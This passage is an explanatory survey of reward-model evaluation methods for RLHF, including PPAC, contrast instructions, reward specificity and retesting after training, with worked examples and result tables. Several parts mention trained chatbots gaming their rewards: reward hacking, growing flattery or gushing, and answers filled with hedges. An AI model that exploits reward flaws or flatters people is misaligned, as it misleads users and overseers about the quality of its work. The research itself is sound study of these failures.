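Wang, Ou and colleagues, in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, argue that pairwise comparisons are too coarse to separate a good reward model from a fairly good one. Their Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC) starts from pairs of preferred and rejected trajectories and constructs behaviours of intermediate quality. A policy here is a rule for choosing actions. The procedure is:

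1. Estimate from the preferred trajectories how valuable each action is if an expert takes over afterwards.
2. Train a first policy to imitate the rejected trajectories.
3. Make the more valuable actions more likely, and repeat until the policy resembles the expert's.
4. Keep K policies from along the way, run each from the same starting situations, and rank them by their average total under the reward model.
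5. Compute Spearman's rank correlation between this ranking and the order in which step 3 produced the policies, and average it over the starting situations.

In step 3, the method multiplies each action's probability by exp(value/α), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If two actions start at 50% each, with values of 1 and 0 and α = 1, the better action's probability rises to 73% after one round and 88% after two. If the value estimates are exact, every round provably improves the policy. If a reward model ranks five such policies correctly except for swapping the third and fourth, the Spearman correlation between its ranking and the correct one is 1 − 6 × 2/(5 × 24) = 0.9.

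Wang and colleagues tested both coefficients on rewards of known quality, in a grid world with a locked door and on a simulated running robot.

| Reward | TAC, grid | PPAC, grid | TAC, robot | PPAC, robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| True reward with shaping | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Small bonus for an unrelated goal | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Large bonus for an unrelated goal | 1.00 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
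| Constant (grid) or random (robot) | −1.00 | −0.94 | −1.00 | −0.93 |

PPAC separates the rewards much better here, but the comparison puts the TAC at a disadvantage. The TAC received trajectories from only two policies, one good and one middling, so any reward that ranked the good one first scored 1. It would also have had finer resolution if a person had ranked five policies. PPAC's advantage is that it supplies the extra policies without more human work.

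The constant reward should arguably score 0, since it contains no information. In the grid world, better policies probably reach the door sooner and collect the constant fewer times, which would explain its score of −0.94. The affect gap of a constant reward is exactly 0.

PPAC also assumes that the preferred trajectories come from an expert who is optimal under the true reward. That was nearly true in these experiments, where the preferred trajectories came from agents trained on the true reward, without human judgments. In chat data, the preferred answer is only the better of two. If raters tended to prefer flattering answers, the constructed policies would become more flattering with each round, and a flattering reward model would get a high PPAC. Wang and colleagues note that a high score applies only to situations in the data, and that the guarantee of improvement weakens with few trajectories.

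### Matching answers to prompts

*The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF* (2023) describes an early test of whether a reward model detects a small but important change in a question. Shen, Chen and colleagues collected pairs of similar prompts that need different answers, which they call contrast instructions. In one pair, the first prompt asks for the primary colours in subtractive colour models (cyan, magenta and yellow), and the second asks for those in additive models (red, green and blue).

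The test uses pairs of prompts, each with its own right answer. Response consistency is how often a prompt's right answer scores higher than the other prompt's answer. Instruction consistency is how often an answer scores higher with its own prompt than with the other one. Reward models built on LLaMA-7B, a small language model of the time, averaged 53.6% for response consistency and 49.4% for instruction consistency over four datasets, where guessing would give 50%. Three of the researchers, deciding by majority on 100 examples, reached 82.8% and 81.7%.

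The free constant for each prompt partly explains the low instruction consistency. A tester can cancel it by comparing the total score of the two correct pairings with the total score of the two swapped pairings, since each prompt appears once on each side. The constant doesn't explain the low response consistency, because that measure compares answers to the same prompt.

We can infer little about current reward models from these figures, but the test is still useful. Replies in real conversations nearly always fit their prompts to some degree, so a reward model that ignores the prompt could still have a positive affect gap. Swapping prompts, as in the control for confounds, would expose an obvious case of this, and using near-identical prompts makes the test harder to pass. Shen and colleagues also report that chatbots trained with more consistent reward models gave more useful answers.

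### Agreement between two learned rewards

When no human standard is available, researchers sometimes learn the reward in two ways and compare the results. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) did this with recordings of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. Both methods infer a reward from what people did. The standard method assumes that people plan for the whole episode, while the new one assumes that they look a limited number of steps ahead and that this number varies with the situation.

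The two rewards correlated at about 0.75 on the crossing task and 0.86 on the highway task. Rewards from two training runs of the same method correlated at 0.80 to 0.85 on the crossing task and 0.83 to 0.88 on the highway task. Changing the method made little more difference than changing the random starting point, so the inferred reward doesn't depend heavily on either assumption about planning.

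A reward model may be wrong even when a second learning method agrees with it. Kim and colleagues divided the crossing task into ten combinations of road position and distance to the nearest car. Both methods gave walking forward a higher reward than waiting in all ten, although participants waited more often than they walked in six. The researchers interpret this as a difference between reward and behaviour, since someone can value getting across and still wait for a car to pass. That is plausible, but both methods learned from the same episodes with closely related algorithms, so their agreement could also come from a shared error.

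A simple model shows why agreement with a person is stronger evidence. Let the two rewards be Q + E + A and Q + E + B, where Q is true quality, E is an error they share, and A and B are separate noise. Let a human signal be Q + N, where N is noise unrelated to the other terms. The variances are 1 each for Q and E, 0.5 each for A and B, and 4 for N.

| | Correlation between the two rewards | Correlation of either reward with the human signal |
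|---|---|---|
| Rewards contain Q | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Rewards don't contain Q | 0.67 | 0.00 |

The correlation with the human signal is low because people's reactions are noisy, but it falls to zero when the rewards contain nothing about quality, whereas the correlation between the two rewards hardly changes. The human signal's advantage as a test disappears if it isn't independent and also contains E.

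### Equally good answers with different scores

Many questions have several equally good answers, which should get the same reward. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, measure this separately from the ability to tell good answers from bad ones. They use two probabilities, where ε is a difference too small to count:

discriminative ability = P(r(a) > r(b) + ε, given that a is better than b)

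specificity = P(|r(a) − r(b)| ≤ ε, given that a and b are equally good)

One prompt asks for a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. Skywork V1, a public reward model, gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. Farah's score was lower than the −18.8 it gave to Jack Sock, a wrong answer.

A model can have perfect discriminative ability and poor specificity. Suppose quality comes in whole steps and each score contains a uniform random error of up to half a step in either direction. Better answers then always score higher, but two equally good answers almost never get the same score. If scores within ε of each other count as equal, and ε is a tenth of a step, discriminative ability between neighbouring levels is 1 − ε²/2 = 99.5%, while specificity is ε(2 − ε) = 19%.

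The public reward models that Viswanathan and colleagues tested show a similar pattern. They used prompts from RewardBench 2 that have several right answers, and set ε to 10% of the spread of scores for each prompt. They also tried a remedy that runs the reward model four times with a random 2% of its internal signals switched off, to estimate how uncertain each score is. It then groups answers whose scores are probably close together and gives every answer in a group the same whole-number reward.

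| Reward model | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Discriminative ability, grouped | Specificity, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% | 42.4% | 97.4% | 52.5% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% | 45.2% | 96.0% | 50.4% |
| GRM | 97.0% | 41.4% | 82.6% | 78.5% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% | 35.4% | 85.4% | 56.0% |

The calculation may understate specificity because it treats all wrong answers to a prompt as equally bad, when some are worse than others.

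The affect gap barely detects this fault. Suppose two good answers please people and two poor ones don't. One reward model scores them 2, 2, −2 and −2, and another scores them 3, 1, −1 and −3. Both have an affect gap of 4 and an AUC of 1. The standardised gap is slightly smaller for the second model, 1.79 against 2.00, but that difference is too small to reveal the problem. Training on the second model's rewards would still push a system towards whatever distinguishes the answer scored 3 from the one scored 1.

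Viswanathan and colleagues demonstrated this with a reward model whose training pairs were 80% about following instructions and 20% about using words such as "possibly" and "maybe". The chatbot trained on its rewards at first followed instructions better, then got worse as it filled its answers with hedges. When trained with grouped rewards, the chatbot hedged less and kept its performance on the main task.

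They also trained a chatbot with the four public reward models and made 24 comparisons between raw and grouped rewards. Grouped rewards did better by more than one standard deviation in ten comparisons and worse by that margin in none. One standard deviation is a lenient threshold with three runs per condition. In one of the 14 comparisons that counted as ties, the average score on mathematics problems fell from 51.6 to 33.4 with grouping because one run failed.

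### What each test can catch

| Test | Data it needs | What it catches that the affect gap misses | What the affect gap can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out preference accuracy | Comparisons kept out of training | Wrong order of two answers to one prompt | A signal free of biases from the comparison task |
| TAC | A person's ranking of attempts with the same start | Wrong order among attempts that all pleased, or all failed to | Evidence about single turns, and from people who weren't asked to rank |
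| PPAC | Preferred and rejected attempts, and a way to run new ones | Wrong order among behaviours of intermediate quality | A human reaction to behaviour that the method assumes is best |
| Contrast instructions | Similar prompts with a good answer to each | Scores that ignore the prompt | Evidence about answers that all fit their prompts |
| Agreement between learned rewards | Two reward models and unlabelled behaviour | Scores that depend on the method or the training run | A chance to detect errors that both models share |
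| Specificity | Groups of answers known to be equally good | Different scores for equally good answers | Evidence that the higher-scoring group pleases people |
| Rewriting, as in RATE | Answers and a language model to rewrite them | Scores that depend on tone or length | Evidence of how people react to the answers |

For a chat reward model, the most useful tests to run alongside an affect test are pairwise accuracy with new raters and specificity. Pairwise accuracy tests how the model ranks answers to the same prompt. Specificity requires no new human reactions once someone has grouped the answers.

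### Predicting the trained system

A reward model is used to train another system, so the most important question about any of these tests is whether reward models that do better on it produce better systems. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, tested this by using nine reward models to train nine copies of the chatbot Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each of 8,000 prompts, a reward model scored 16 answers, and its copy of the chatbot learned to prefer the highest-scoring answer to another of the 16. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190 votes between the trained chatbots without knowing which was which.

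The nine chatbots' Arena ratings ranged from 1172 to 1216, and the original chatbot's was 1178. Four of the nine scored below the original, though by less than the margin of error. The largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-rated chatbot.

Pairwise accuracy on human preferences was the best predictor of these ratings. Frick and colleagues also used each reward model to rank 20 existing chatbots and compared the rankings with human ones. Those rank correlations had almost no relation to the ratings. Frick and colleagues suggest that accuracy is more useful because it measures every pair separately, while a ranking of chatbots averages over many answers. The TAC also uses a rank correlation, but on individual behaviours, so this result doesn't count against it. The affect gap does average over many answers. Comparing pleased and other reactions within the same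 prompt would make it more like pairwise accuracy.

A reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories predicted the final ratings better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. Frick and colleagues' explanation is that training can exploit a weakness in any one area. For an affect test, this is a reason to look at the topic with the smallest gap as well as the average gap. But 0.80 is the highest correlation from many combinations, and with nine models its 95% interval runs from about 0.3 to 0.96, even before allowing for picking the highest. The accuracy figures and the final ratings both come from Arena votes, so some of the agreement may reflect what Arena voters like.

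Frick and colleagues did not measure affect. The nearest evidence comes from the GELI experiments, where a larger affect gap did not mean a better chatbot. Those experiments compared few rewards, and the ones with large gaps had learned from face labels, so we still don't know whether an independent affect gap predicts anything. A study with 80% power to detect a true correlation of 0.5 would need about 29 reward models, each with its own training run and human evaluation.

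Accuracy isn't enough either, because a reward model can rank every answer correctly while giving them all nearly the same score. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), Razin, Wang and colleagues prove that policy-gradient training, which relies on score differences, is slow when the answers a system is likely to produce all get nearly the same score. The minimum time to reach a given improvement scales as the variance of these scores to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance to a thousandth makes this minimum ten times as long.

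The main experiment used another reward model in place of human judgment. It compared how much a small chatbot improved when trained with each of several reward models, after all the rewards were put on the same scale. One reward model ranked answers perfectly but had been deliberately altered to give them similar scores, and it improved the chatbot more slowly than less accurate models did. Across the models, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the true improvement after one pass through the data, and the average of variance and accuracy correlated at 0.94. Accuracy alone correlated negatively, partly because the set included the altered model. Variance matters less in rejection sampling, where a perfectly accurate model is always the best choice.

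High variance in a reward model's scores helps only if it comes from real differences in quality. Viswanathan and colleagues make this point in reply to the work on variance, and Razin and colleagues' results support it. Among the public reward models they tried, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own scores, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise correspondingly.

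The standardised gap can be large because scores differ between prompts, even if the reward model gives nearly the same score to every answer to any one prompt. A tester can check for this by sampling several answers to each prompt from the system that developers plan to train, and reporting the spread of scores within each prompt.

### Repeating the check after training

A reward model may be accurate on ordinary answers but inaccurate on answers from the chatbot it is used to train. Razin and colleagues trained five reward models on different mixes of a chatbot's answers and answers from a standard dataset, then measured each model's accuracy on both kinds.

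| Share of training prompts with the chatbot's own answers | 100% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the chatbot's answers | 66.0% | 65.6% | 64.0% | 61.6% | 58.7% |
| Accuracy on the standard dataset | 63.0% | 73.2% | 75.8% | 75.4% | 76.2% |

The reward model that performed best on the standard dataset was the worst on the chatbot's answers. Training with models of this kind gave poor results and tended to cause reward hacking. The chatbot produced these answers before reward training, which moves its answers further from those in the standard dataset.

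The affect gap can change sign. Suppose a reward model scores poor replies 0, good replies 1 and gushing replies 2. People are pleased by 20% of the poor replies, 60% of the good ones and 10% of the gushing ones.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Good replies | 49% | 50% |
| Poor replies | 49% | 10% |
| Gushing replies | 2% | 40% |
| Mean reward | 0.53 | 1.30 |
| Share of replies that please | 39% | 36% |
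| Affect gap | +0.37 | −0.38 |

Before training, gushing replies are too rare to affect the averages much, so the reward model passes. Training makes them common because they score highest. The mean reward more than doubles, but slightly fewer people are pleased. The negative gap appears only in a new test on the trained system's replies.

The new test needs fresh conversations, because people have to react to what the trained system writes. It also needs fresh checks of the affect labels, since a classifier's error rates may differ for the new style of reply. If training happens in stages, repeating the test at each stage can catch the change before it is large.

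A smaller gap after training doesn't always mean that the reward model has become worse. Suppose a perfect reward model gives 1 to good replies and 0 to poor ones, and the reactions are the same as before. If half the replies are good, the gap is 0.42. If training raises that share to 95%, the gap falls to 0.08 and the standardised gap falls from 0.83 to 0.36, because few poor replies remain for comparison. To distinguish this from a real failure, the tester can randomly mix in some replies from the system before training, where that is safe, and report the gap for each system's replies as well as for the mixture.
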